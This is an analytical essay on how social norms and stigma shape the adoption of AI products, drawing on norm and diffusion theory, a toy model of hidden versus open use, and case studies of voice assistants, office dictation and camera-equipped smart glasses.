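# Social norms and stigma as informal checks on AI adoption

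## How social norms affect the spread of a technology

Social norms and stigma are informal checks on behaviour, including the use of technology. They work through other people's approval and disapproval rather than legal enforcement. Someone who talks to a phone on a train, hands in a report that a chatbot drafted, or spends the evening talking to an AI companion may get a stare, a joke, a lower mark or a reputation for laziness. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig lists norms as one of four forces that regulate behaviour, along with law, markets and the design of technology itself.

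It is hard to tell whether disapproval has held back artificial intelligence (AI). Disapproval may have slowed the uptake of AI, changed where and how people use it, or only led them to hide their use. In all three cases, few people would be visibly using AI. Distinguishing between these cases takes some tools from sociology and psychology, most of them decades older than chatbots.

### Norms and stigma

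A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. This condenses a definition in *The Grammar of Society*, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, which sets four conditions. People must know the rule and the situations it covers, believe that enough others follow it, believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and be willing to comply because they hold those beliefs. For some people, that expectation is reason enough to comply, while others comply only if they also think they may be punished or rewarded. Suppose there is an unwritten rule against talking to a machine in a crowded railway carriage. A commuter who knows the rule keeps silent as long as she thinks that other passengers keep silent and would mind if she spoke. If she stops believing either thing, she loses her reason to comply, even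 though her own tastes have not changed. Brushing one's teeth, an example from Bicchieri, is not a social norm in this sense because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

A sanction is a penalty that others impose for breaking a norm. Bicchieri describes sanctions ranging from gossip to open censure and ostracism, and she notes that some norms have no enforcement at all. People's expectations of one another can be enough to sustain a norm, even when those expectations are mistaken. Bicchieri cites a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon would have rented to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most people misjudge what most others privately do or think. It can allow a norm to persist even when hardly anyone believes in it.

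"Norm" also has two everyday meanings, and for AI they often conflict. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren distinguished the descriptive norm, what most people do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. Both norms influence people through what they believe others do or approve of. The researchers tested the difference on 139 hospital visitors returning to their cars in a parking garage. They scattered litter on the floor for some visitors and swept it clean for the rest. Each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, and there was no bin. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Presumably everybody in both groups knew that littering is wrong, so the injunctive norm was the same and the difference came from the evidence of what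 others did.

In the same experiment, half the visitors saw a confederate throw a handbill on the floor. In the littered garage 54% of them then littered, but in the clean garage only 6% did, fewer than the 14% who littered there after the confederate had just walked by. Cialdini and colleagues took this to mean that a lone offender in a clean place draws attention to how well everyone else behaves. The drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant on its own, and neither was a similar drop, from 18% to 10%, when they put a single handbill on a clean path in an amusement park. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, summarised in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that the cleanliness of the setting affected behaviour, but in that study a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. So it is unclear whether the first person to wear camera glasses into a café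 strengthens the norm against them, by reminding everyone that nobody else wears them, or weakens it, by making it look possible to wear them.

Stigma is a mark that lowers a person in the eyes of others, in this case the mark of being an AI user, whereas a norm applies to an act. The word is Greek and referred to signs cut or burned into the skin of slaves and criminals. Its modern sense owes most to the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma: Notes on the Management of Spoiled Identity*. Goffman argued that no attribute is discrediting in itself, since the same attribute can disgrace one kind of person and confirm that another is ordinary. Using a language model, for example, might be scandalous for a novelist and unremarkable for a programmer.

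Goffman also distinguished people whose mark others already know about, whom he called discredited, from people whose mark could still be discovered, whom he called discreditable. A discreditable person's problem is controlling information, such as whom to tell and how to pass as someone without the mark. In his account, people manage stigma mainly by concealment. This fits AI use fairly closely. Other people can't tell by looking at someone that software wrote her email, so most AI users are at worst discreditable. The exceptions are people who use products that others can see or hear them using, such as voice assistants and camera glasses.

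### Where norms enter the study of adoption

Researchers who study technology adoption have mostly treated norms as one factor among many. The best-known scheme comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who held that the speed of adoption depends on how people perceive five attributes of an innovation. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists these as relative advantage over what came before, complexity, the chance to try it on a small scale, compatibility and observability. Norms fall under compatibility, the fit between an innovation and the values, experiences and needs of potential adopters.

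Writers use "observability" in two senses. In Rogers's scheme it is the visibility of an innovation's results. LibreTexts' *Diffusion of Innovation* describes people adopting more readily when they see others adopt successfully, which is closer to the visibility of use. With a hybrid maize or a new bicycle, the results and the use are usually visible together, but people can read a letter written with a chatbot without seeing how it was written. From here on, observability means how easily others can see that someone is using a technology. Rogers expected visibility to help an innovation spread, and it does when onlookers are curious or impressed. If they disapprove, it exposes the user to sanction.

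Researchers studying office software developed a second approach, asking employees what they thought of a new system and then measuring whether they intended to use it. They started from the technology acceptance model, which was based on how useful and how easy to use people found the system. Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis added social influence in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), usually known as TAM2. One addition was the "subjective norm", a person's perception of whether the people who matter to them think they should do something. The study followed 156 people at four organisations, two where use was voluntary and two where it was mandatory, from before the new system arrived until three months after. The extended model accounted for between 34% and 52% of the variation in people's intention to use the system.

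In *User Acceptance of IT*, Venkatesh and colleagues (2003) tested eight competing models on data from 215 employees and combined them into one, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). Subjective norm and similar constructs had a significant direct effect on intention only where the employer required use. Even there, the effect faded as people gained experience and was gone by the last of three measurements. The explanation is compliance. People go along with others' wishes when those others can reward or punish them, especially when they know too little to judge for themselves. Where use is voluntary, other people's opinions work more indirectly, by changing what someone believes about the system or by offering the prospect of higher status.

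Read quickly, that suggests that opinion hardly matters for products people choose freely, which would cover most consumer AI. I doubt the finding stretches that far, 

because the questionnaires recorded pressure in one direction only. Employees rated statements such as "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system", or said whether users had more prestige than non-users. Someone whose colleagues sneered at the software and someone whose colleagues had no view of it would both have disagreed, and the scale could not tell them apart. What Venkatesh and colleagues measured is closer to a counter-norm, a norm that pushes the other way, here the expectation that a competent person uses the tool. Their result says little about stigma in either kind of workplace.

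Later research doesn't fill the gap. Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled 1,935 samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries. Intention to use correlated most strongly with habit and compatibility (0.66 each) and expected usefulness (0.64). The standard questions about compatibility ask whether a system suits the way a person likes to work, so a high score may have nothing to do with other people's opinions. Blut and colleagues also criticize the literature because few of the many studies that used the theory tested it in its original form, with conditions such as voluntariness included.

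### Thresholds

Surveys of this kind treat each person's decision separately. A norm links these decisions, because the penalty for breaking it depends on how many others break it too. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) modeled this kind of dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the perceived benefits of joining in exceed the perceived drawbacks. His main example was a riot, where the biggest drawback is the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows. He also listed the spread of innovations as an application, with the example of women in Korean villages who wait to try birth control until some share of their fellow villagers have done so.

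Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the first person riots, because nobody else will join after a single example. The two crowds are almost identical, but one produces 100 rioters and the other produces one. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Likewise, many people in a town where nobody wears smart glasses may want a pair.

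Threshold models are sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds partly because they assume that people follow those thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally acted too early or failed to act. A little of this randomness made the group's behaviour easier to predict, because someone acting early by mistake could bridge a gap in the thresholds. Such a mistake could also start a cascade in a group where nobody would otherwise go first, and the effect grew with the size of the group. In a large population, the lack of a willing first adopter therefore shouldn't block a popular technology for long, provided that other people can see those who adopt it by mistake.

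### Open use, hidden use and no use

That condition is the weak point when the technology is a chatbot. Granovetter's rioters can only riot or stay out, but an AI user can also use the chatbot and tell no one. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

Let *b* be the benefit a person gets from the technology, *s* the sanction for being the only visible user, and *x* the share of people whom others can see using it. Assume that the sanction shrinks in proportion as visible use spreads. Then:

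- open use is worth *b* − *s*(1 − *x*);
- hidden use is worth *b* − *h*, where *h* is the cost of hiding, such as the effort of covering one's tracks and the lost chance to swap tips;
- abstaining is worth 0.

Suppose using a technology brings a benefit *b* = 3, and hiding that use takes effort *h* = 1. Open use carries a stigma of *s*(1 − *x*), where *s* = 8 and *x* is the share of people who use the technology openly. When nobody uses it openly, open use is worth 3 − 8 = −5 and hidden use is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so everyone hides. Open use becomes better than hiding only when 8(1 − *x*) falls below 1, which happens once *x* passes 0.875. If hiding is impossible, as it nearly is with a device that one has to speak to, people abstain until 8(1 − *x*) falls below 3, at *x* = 0.625. In general, the tipping point is 1 − *h*/*s* for people who can hide their use (with *h* < *b*) and 1 − *b*/*s* for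 people who can't.

Stigma therefore blocks adoption only where people cannot hide their use, or where the burden of hiding it outweighs the technology's benefit to them. Elsewhere, it changes only how much use others see. With the numbers above, if people can hide their use, everyone uses the technology and *x* stays at zero.

Hiding use of the technology also helps preserve the norm. The table holds *b* at 3 and *h* at 1 and varies the sanction, because some people have less to lose from disapproval than others.

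| Sanction *s* | Visible share needed for open use if hiding is impossible | Visible share needed if hiding is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The person in the bottom row would use the technology openly from the start if she could not hide it, and others could then follow her. When she can hide it, she prefers to do so until half the population uses it openly, so she no longer starts the cascade. Bicchieri similarly hypothesises that norms on private behaviour may outlast other norms because nobody observes whether people comply, and may decay very quickly once people learn how common deviance is. In the model, a credible announcement that everyone already uses the technology would raise the perceived *x* to 1, and open use, then worth 3, would immediately become better than hiding.

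Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that secret use stays secret. If a secret user is exposed with probability *p*, and exposure brings the full sanction of 8, hidden use is worth 2 − 8*p*, so abstaining is better once *p* exceeds one in four. A reliable detector of AI text would matter because it would raise *p*. The second is that the sanction shrinks as use spreads. This is plausible when the people who disapprove are potential users themselves, but much less so when they are bystanders harmed by the technology. People filmed by strangers, for example, may mind the fiftieth camera as much as the first. If *s* stays at 8 however many others adopt, open use is always worth −5 and there is no tipping point.

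### What to look for in each case

People may respond to disapproval of a technology by abstaining, by using it secretly in the situation where others object, or by moving the use elsewhere, for example by dictating messages in a parked car but typing them on the bus. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described an extreme case of this kind of shift among the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help that they would then have to repay. Makers may also change the product so that it is less offensive or less noticeable. Only abstaining removes a user altogether. Moving the use reduces the hours of use, hiding it may leave them unchanged, and a redesign can increase them.

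Low use is weak evidence of stigma, because people also avoid products that are bad, expensive or intrusive. The most useful comparison is between how people use the same product in front of different audiences. A voice assistant costs the same and mishears its owner both at home and on a bus, so someone who happily uses it alone in the kitchen but never on the bus is probably reacting to the other passengers. That reaction may be a concern for privacy rather than embarrassment, since she may not want strangers to hear about her doctor's appointment. A harmless request, such as asking for tomorrow's weather, helps to separate the two. If she won't ask for that aloud on the bus either, embarrassment is the likelier explanation.

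When people work out of sight, researchers can show evaluators identical work and vary only whether they disclose that AI helped produce it. The difference in ratings is the social evaluation penalty for using AI. Such an experiment can establish that a sanction exists, but not that people change their behaviour to avoid it. Testing that requires comparing what people do when they expect the evaluator to find out with what they do when they don't.

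Total use is the hardest quantity to measure accurately. Surveys are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good rather than true ones, and people who hide their use from colleagues because of stigma may also hide it from an interviewer. Server logs and sales records avoid this bias, and the amount by which they exceed reported use is a rough measure of concealment. Timing can also help distinguish social causes from others. A fall in use after a price rise or a botched update needs no social explanation, but if open use jumps in the week after an office learns how many of its staff already have the same tool, and the price hasn't changed, the jump is difficult to explain without social influence.

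## Voice assistants: speaking to a machine in front of others

Apple launched Siri in 2011 with advertisements that presented speech as the future way to use a phone. Voice assistants like Siri carry out spoken commands and usually answer aloud, so their use is hard to hide from people nearby. If strangers' disapproval can hold back a technology, the effect should be visible here.

Voice assistants also often worked badly, which makes it hard to tell how much stigma limited their use. Voicebot's *Voice Assistant Consumer Adoption Report 2018* attributes Siri's early struggles to performance that fell short of the commercials and systems that weren't ready for the demand. Siri later reached 375 million monthly users, but its functions hardly developed. Someone who stopped using it on the bus may have disliked the stares or just been tired of repeating herself.

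### The 3% figure

The most quoted evidence of embarrassment is a survey of 500 US consumers that the market research firm Creative Strategies published in June 2016. *You're Embarrassed to Use Siri In Public, Aren't You?* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that 98% of iPhone owners had tried Siri, but only 3% used it in public. Among Android owners, 12% used Google's assistant in public, and the figure for all assistants together was 6%. Creative Strategies concluded that people were still uncomfortable talking to their devices, and found this surprising in a country where people talk loudly on the phone in public.

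Journalists made stronger claims. Digital Journal's *Do you use Siri in public?* claimed in its headline that 97% of Americans were too embarrassed to do so, and Lovejoy wrote in *Survey finds that 98% have used Siri* that only 3% of iPhone users had ever used it in public.

The other results make that reading unlikely. Across all assistants, 51% of respondents used them in the car, 39% at home, 6% in public and 1.3% at work, for a total of 97.3%. If people could have named every place where they had ever used an assistant, the total should have been well over 100%, since many would have used one both in the car and at home. The total suggests that each person named only the place where they used an assistant most. Statista's *Where People Use Voice Assistants* also describes these as the places where people "mainly use" their assistants. The 3% would then be the iPhone owners who used Siri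 in public more than anywhere else, and it would leave out someone who spoke to Siri every morning in the car and twice a week on the street.

If people could give only one answer, the gap between iPhone and Android owners may have arisen because iPhone owners used Siri more while driving. A high share for one place would lower the others, and The Next Web's *Study* (2016) gives the share for the car as 62% among iPhone owners and 37% among Android owners. iPhone owners may have been just as willing to talk on the street. Creative Strategies instead attributed the gap to Android users who had once owned walkie-talkie-style phones and were used to speaking into a handset. The numbers of people are also small, since the combined averages fit a panel in which about 60% owned iPhones, and the famous 3% of iPhone owners would then be about nine people.

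A second figure, that 20% felt uncomfortable talking to their technology, applies only to people who had never used a voice assistant, though The Next Web reported it as 20% of everyone polled. According to the passage of the survey quoted in MacTrast's *Survey*, 2% of iPhone owners had never used Siri and 4% of Android owners had never used Google's assistant. In a panel of 500, that is 10 to 20 people, so the 20% who felt uncomfortable were two to four people.

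People mostly used voice assistants in cars and at home. Embarrassment could explain this, but so could hands-free driving laws, as Creative Strategies itself suggested, or background noise, which makes speech recognition worse. Most active users, 70% for Siri and 62% for Google's assistant, said they used it only rarely or sometimes. The presence of strangers doesn't easily explain this infrequent use, since so much of it took place in private.

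### Embarrassment, privacy, errors and usefulness

Studies that include a comparison give better evidence. Easwara Moorthy and Vu (2014), in *Voice Activated Personal Assistant*, surveyed US smartphone users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the fuller version of the study, they asked how likely people were to use a voice assistant or the phone's keyboard, in private or public places, for private or non-private information. Respondents preferred to use the voice assistant in private places but had no preference about where they typed, so being in public discouraged them from speaking to their phones but not from using them in other ways.

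Part of the reluctance was about privacy. Respondents were warier of sending private information than non-private information, and the difference was larger in public places and with the voice assistant. Part of it was probably social, since people said they were more likely to use the assistant where they rated its use as more socially acceptable. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who dislikes voice assistants might rate them low on both. The respondents were also rating imagined situations, and the comparison with a keyboard doesn't control for noise, which interferes with dictation but not typing.

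Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues recruited 20 people from a university community for *What can I help you with?* (2017). Most of them rarely or never used Siri. Each participant tried six tasks with it, such as checking the weather and sending a text, and discussed the experience the next day in one of five focus groups of three to five people. Social embarrassment was the main reason they gave for not using Siri in public. Several added that people of their nationality don't talk to their phones on a bus, and that onlookers would criticise them for it. Some said they would leave the room to use Siri.

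Participants said that a phone call in public was not awkward, but that speaking to Siri was like talking to a wall. A phone call is at least as loud as a request for tomorrow's weather and usually reveals more. If noise or eavesdropping were the whole problem, people would avoid calls as well. The contrast suggests a norm against speaking aloud to a machine, while speaking aloud to a person is normal. The evidence is only a few dozen remarks made in small groups, though, and Cowan and colleagues also found that people worried about annoying those around them.

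The same participants also had many complaints unrelated to being around other people. Siri made them unlock the phone or tap the screen during supposedly hands-free tasks, opened Apple's maps when they wanted Google's, and misheard their accents. Some turned features off when they learned that Apple was keeping data on them. Embarrassment explains why they didn't use Siri on the bus, but these complaints better explain why they also seldom used it at home.

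Errors and embarrassment also make each other worse, since a speaker has to repeat a failed command, louder, in front of the same people. The link is clearest among people who stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* quotes one who was "reluctant to use voice commands in public because of my speech impediment" and another who became nervous beforehand, thinking the software would work only if the words came out fluently. Others found it easier to talk to devices than to people. Better speech recognition should reduce embarrassment even if the norm doesn't change, because people would repeat themselves less.

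Being seen and being overheard are separate worries. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a paper on robot tutors, cites a school study in which adolescents wanted their conversations with a robot to be visible to others but not audible. It also cites research on hospitality services in which people worried more about social judgement when using voice input than when using a touchscreen. That worry was associated with less acceptance of the service and less willingness to share information with it.

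Occasionally people object to the AI rather than to talking aloud. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, put a talking robot in a large British church for three days. One visitor, who happily spoke to ChatGPT on the phone, refused to talk to the robot because they did not want to be seen using "AI in public". Another was afraid of disturbing the quiet and of being looked at. The first visitor's refusal is a rare case of stigma in the strict sense, but the evidence is a single remark in field notes.

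Lack of interest was the most common reason people gave for not using voice assistants. Olmstead (2017), in *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants, mostly on their smartphones*, reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 61% of non-users said they weren't interested, 28% had no device with the feature, 27% were concerned about privacy and 18% found the assistants too complicated. Olmstead doesn't list embarrassment, possibly because Pew did not offer it as an answer. Research Live (2017) covered another survey that year, in which 54% of people had not used voice technology and were not interested in doing so, mainly because they could not see the benefit.

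### Into cars and kitchens

Meanwhile, voice assistants spread in places without strangers. In 2014 Amazon released the Echo, a speaker designed for the home, with the assistant Alexa. When the Creative Strategies survey came out two years later, PhoneArena's *Most of us have tried Siri, Cortana or Google Voice* noted that the Echo was selling very well and concluded that people had no problem giving orders to a device at home.

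According to Olmstead, 46% of US adults used a voice assistant by spring 2017, with 42% using one on a phone and 8% on a stand-alone speaker. Keeping their hands free was the most common major reason, given by 55% of users. A post-holiday survey by Adobe, covered by Digital Trends, put speaker ownership in double figures and found that about a third of consumers preferred speakers to other kinds of voice assistant. Ipsos' *Finding Your Voice* (2019) reports that more than 60% of British smartphone users were using an assistant at least once a month by early 2019. The surveys cover different populations and define use differently, so they don't give a growth rate, but none of them suggests that stigma had stopped people from adopting voice assistants.

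The success of home speakers isn't a clean test of embarrassment, because speakers also worked better. In a PwC survey, people were least satisfied with the assistants on phones (38% were very satisfied) and complained that these didn't understand them and weren't reliable or accurate. A kitchen is also usually quieter than a street. Privacy is easier to rule out as the reason people moved to speakers. In *What's up with Privacy?* (2017), a study of home assistants, hacking was the most common concern in a user survey, at 68.63%, yet online reviewers were very positive about using the devices every day. A home speaker is always listening for its name, so it doesn't protect users from the company that made it, but it does let them talk without other passengers overhearing.

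Many people used voice assistants, but mostly for a few basic tasks. 9to5Mac's *Seven years later, people still haven’t changed how they use Siri* reports a survey in which most use still fell into the same five basic categories as in 2018. Even people who could speak freely at home found few uses for these products, which suggests that greater public tolerance of talking to a machine wouldn't have added much use outside the home.

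People are still reluctant to use voice assistants in public. In May 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults where they would take part in an interview conducted by a digital voice assistant. *Where voice-assistant interviews feel acceptable* (2026) reports that 63% would do it while relaxing at home, 44% during household chores and 31% while driving, but only 17% in public places and 14% on public transport, while 21% chose none of these. People could pick several situations, so the low public figures mean that few would do it there at all, which is how readers misread the 3% figure in 2016. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason, since 82% were at least somewhat familiar with voice assistants.

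An interview is an unusual use of a voice assistant, however. It takes longer than asking for the weather and may touch on matters that people would rather not discuss in front of strangers, so the question measures concern about privacy as well as embarrassment. An audience also isn't the only consideration. The figure was lower for driving than for chores, even though a driver alone in a car can speak freely, because driving requires attention to the road.

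### Dictation at work

Chatbots have made speaking to a computer more useful. Software such as Wispr Flow turns rambling speech into clean text and passes it to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Brejlová's *Klávesnice může být příští obětí umělé inteligence* cites Wispr's claim that people type instructions at about 45 words a minute but can speak at up to 220. It also cites OpenAI's figure that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice or dictation features.

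In 2016 almost nobody named the office as the place where they used a voice assistant. Ten years later, an investor told the *Wall Street Journal* that visiting an AI company was like walking into a high-end call centre, because everyone was talking to their agents (Il Post, *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI*, 2026). *Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution* (Lee, 2026) quotes the *Journal*'s description of start-up offices as "dens of din". These accounts come from journalists reporting on technology firms, often with investors or the makers of dictation software as their sources. They are good evidence that some people talk to AI at work, but not of how common this is outside such firms.

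An etiquette has developed around speaking to a machine in front of others. The Week's *The changing sounds of the office* describes workers who keep their voices low when dictating and wear headphones to block out their neighbours' dictation. It adds that talking to yourself is still a little embarrassing. The practice can also cause friction at home, as in the *Journal* story that Landymore covered under the title *Husband Alarmed as Wife Starts Whispering Quietly to Her Computer*.

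People disapprove of office dictation because it seems odd and because it is noisy, and only the first objection weakens as the practice spreads. It is harder to think a colleague odd for muttering at a screen when half the room is doing it, and a start-up full of enthusiasts may already have passed the tipping point. But every additional speaker makes the noise worse. Allwork.Space's *AI dictation tools turn offices into louder more vocal workspaces* (2026) describes this problem in open-plan offices. A firm could therefore lose the stigma entirely and still need a rule against dictating at one's desk.

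Speaking to an assistant also lets people nearby know that someone is using AI. In research that the software company Atlassian published in *AI made your people faster*, 37% of people preferred not to let others know when AI was assisting them. They can type a prompt unnoticed, but colleagues in an open-plan office could hear them dictate one.

Companies have responded with hardware. Il Post describes earbuds from the start-up Subtle that can transcribe a whisper, and a mask from Talk Technologies that covers the speaker's mouth so that nobody can read their lips. In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, an Israeli start-up with technology similar to Subtle's. The earbuds reduce noise and the risk of being overheard, two complaints that persist as more people dictate. The mask also keeps the words private, but wearing one at work is hardly less conspicuous than mumbling.

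A simpler method is to look as if one is making a phone call. Brejlová describes Sara Maldon, an AI specialist and start-up founder, who gives work to her AI agents at airports with her phone to her ear, as if she were talking to a person. Brejlová doesn't suggest that Maldon is hiding anything, but onlookers see what appears to be a phone call, the one kind of talking to a phone that Cowan's participants had found perfectly normal.

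### Saying less

Designers have also tried to reduce how much users have to say. *SpeechLess* (Kim, Jadeja and colleagues, 2026) began with a study in which eight people wore Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses for a week, at least six hours a day. The wearers avoided speaking to the assistant in libraries, lectures and offices even when they wanted its help. One wanted to look something up in class but couldn't "without disturbing everyone".

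The researchers then built an assistant that remembers earlier questions along with the place, the time and what the user was looking at. A user at a familiar bus stop can ask "When does the next M11 bus arrive?", say only "M11 bus?", or silently press a button and let the software infer the question. In a laboratory test with 18 people, the assistant correctly answered 95.4% of full questions, 86.7% of shortened ones and 83.3% of silent ones. The shortened questions used about half as many words as the full ones.

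To test it among strangers, Kim and colleagues gave 13 people a phone version for a week and told them to use it alone in various public and private places. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the difficulty of asking questions in public at 4.28 for full spoken questions and 2.63 for shortened or silent ones. One participant got "some stares" for speaking in a quiet place and switched to the silent mode. In 63% of the 57 diary entries, participants preferred saying less or nothing.

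The laboratory results suggest that this last figure isn't a measure of embarrassment. With no strangers present, 12 of the 18 laboratory participants (67%) also ranked the shortened or the silent mode first. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that an audience made the preference any stronger. Shortened questions also took less effort. Laboratory participants rated the mental demand of recalling stored information at 47.8 out of 100 with full questions and 25.0 with shortened ones. The difficulty ratings are better evidence that people mind being heard, although the participants knew which modes were new and may have rated them more favorably for that reason.

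## Smart glasses: disapproval from the people being filmed

The eight people who wore Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for Kim and colleagues worried about disturbing a lecture or a library. Other people in the room had another reason to object, because the glasses contain a camera. Smart glasses are spectacles with a computer, microphones, speakers and usually a camera in the frame, and companies have tried twice to sell them to the general public. Google Glass reached its first testers in 2013 and was off the consumer market by early 2015. Meta has sold millions of pairs with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, but by mid-2026 critics were calling them "pervert glasses".

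Disapproval of smart glasses rests on a possible harm to other people. A passenger wearing a camera can film the rest of the carriage and post the footage online, and the people in it may never find out. Disapproval of voice assistants mostly does not rest on such harm, because a passenger who asks Siri for the weather mostly embarrasses herself.

### Google Glass and the "Glassholes"

Glass was a light frame with a tiny display above one eye and a camera beside it. Google took the first orders from developers at its conference in June 2012, then ran an online contest whose 8,000 winners could also buy the device for $1,500. Google began delivering Glass to these testers, whom it called Explorers, in April 2013. The US public could buy Glass from April 2014 and the British public from June, for £1,000. Google halted sales in January 2015.

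People objected to Google Glass before most of the public had seen a pair. In March 2013 the 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar, announced a ban on Glass. Its owner described the ban as partly a joke and partly serious, since his regulars did not want strangers filming them. Several San Francisco bars later adopted the same rule. By February 2014 wearers had been nicknamed "Glassholes". That month a wearer in San Francisco reported that someone had snatched the device off her face in a bar where other customers had objected to it.

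In June 2014 the American cinema chain Alamo Drafthouse banned Google Glass from its auditoriums, and the trade body for British cinemas asked customers not to wear it. The cinemas were worried about piracy and would probably have kept wearable cameras out even if nobody in the audience minded, so the bans in bars are better evidence of a norm.

Google responded, also in February 2014, with a list of dos and don'ts for Explorers. Google told them to ask permission before filming people, to switch Glass off wherever phones had to be off, and to be patient with curious strangers. It also told them not to be "creepy or rude", and gave "Glasshole" as a synonym. The advice was based on the assumption that bad manners had caused the disapproval and that improving them would end it. But bystanders could not easily tell whether a wearer was following the advice, because wearers held their heads the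 same way whether they were filming someone or just looking at them.

People still disagree about whether disapproval caused Google Glass to fail. The Week's *Smart glasses* (2026) quotes the journalist Anthony Cuthbertson, who blames privacy concerns. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, likewise attributes the failure of smart glasses to public disapproval. But Glass was also expensive, looked odd and did little that a phone didn't already do, and few people had the chance to reject it. Google reported that the first batch for the public sold out in a day, but the stock was small, so neither the quick sale nor the small number of wearers shows much about demand.

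In the toy model of open and hidden use, people who can't hide a device don't use it if the sanction on its first visible users exceeds the benefit. Google Glass offered so little for $1,500 that mild mockery might have been enough to put people off, and they might have tolerated the same mockery for a more useful device.

In 2017, after trials in the factories of firms such as Boeing and GE, Google released an edition of Glass for companies, which it sold until March 2023. This fits more than one explanation of why the consumer version failed. Factories have few strangers in them, which supports the view that strangers' objections were the cause. But a firm can also justify the price for a mechanic who needs both hands free, so the consumer version may have failed because of its price and lack of uses.

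### Cameras in ordinary frames

Meta and EssilorLuxottica removed most of these obstacles at once. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, introduced in 2023, started at $299, about a fifth of the price of Glass. They play music, make calls, answer spoken questions and record video, and they look like a well-known brand of sunglasses. Pero points out that most people are more comfortable with Ray-Ban than with Meta.

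Ordinary frames also made the device hard to spot, which spares the wearer from stares but gives people nearby less warning. In Goffman's terms, Glass wearers were discredited because anyone could see the device, while someone in Ray-Bans is only discreditable because others must look closely to find the camera. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in October 2026 that people nearby may not realise that such glasses are processing their data, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026).

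Meta's safeguard is a small light on the frame that comes on during recording. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in May 2026 that the light is hard to notice on a sunny day, even from close by. Meta says the camera stops working if someone covers the light, but people have found ways around this. When the Dutch Consumers' Association called for a European ban on the glasses in their current form, it noted that shops sell stickers for getting around the safeguard (ioplus, *Consumer Association warns*). *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a side market in drilling out the lights.

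Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses tripled in the first half of 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ray-Ban Meta glasses help EssilorLuxottica boost sales*, and The Week puts the total for that year at 7 million pairs. A camera on the face evidently didn't prevent mass adoption. But price, looks and usefulness had all changed since Google Glass, so the sales can't show which of them had held Glass back.

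### From secret filming to "pervert glasses"

The videos that turned opinion against smart glasses mostly showed women. According to RTÉ, many women described being approached on a beach or in a gym by a man who asked for their number while secretly filming them. The clips spread online, especially on Meta's own platforms. The journalist Mia Sato, cited in The Week, reported that customers were also targeting shop and service workers with pranks for likes. In August 2026, a viral TikTok video showed a woman confronting a doctor for wearing smart glasses during a consultation that required the patient to undress.

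By 4 August, the marketing trade press was using the label "pervert glasses" in headlines, such as MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (2026). In November, the Macquarie Dictionary, the standard reference for Australian English, made it word of the year. The term won both the committee's award and the public vote (Woodley, 2026, *Macquarie Dictionary just crowned Australia's Word of the Year 2026*). The previous two winners, "enshittification" in 2024 and "AI slop" in 2025, were also disparaging terms about technology.

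Macquarie's editors gave several reasons for their choice, including the spread of AI products, worries about surveillance in shopping centres and the "manosphere", a loose network of misogynist online communities. They thought "pervert glasses" described the year more accurately than "smart glasses" or "camera glasses", according to Daily Baltic's *Macquarie names pervert glasses its word of the year* (2026). The award is good evidence that the phrase and the attitude behind it had spread in Australia, but it doesn't show what people there wore.

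"Glasshole" was an insult for a person, and Google's etiquette list implied that considerate wearers could avoid earning it. "Pervert glasses" is a name for the product, and it implies that anyone who wears a pair has a sexual motive, however well they behave. This makes the newer label closer to stigma in the strict sense.

In the summer of 2026, at an open-air performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, a parent of one of the young actors accused a correspondent of The Economist of covertly filming the play with his Ray-Ban Metas. The glasses' electronics were dead, because he had lost the charging case a year earlier and wore them only as sunglasses. He writes in the magazine's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against 'pervert glasses'* (2026) that he has felt creepy wearing them ever since.

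### Bans and a warning to buyers

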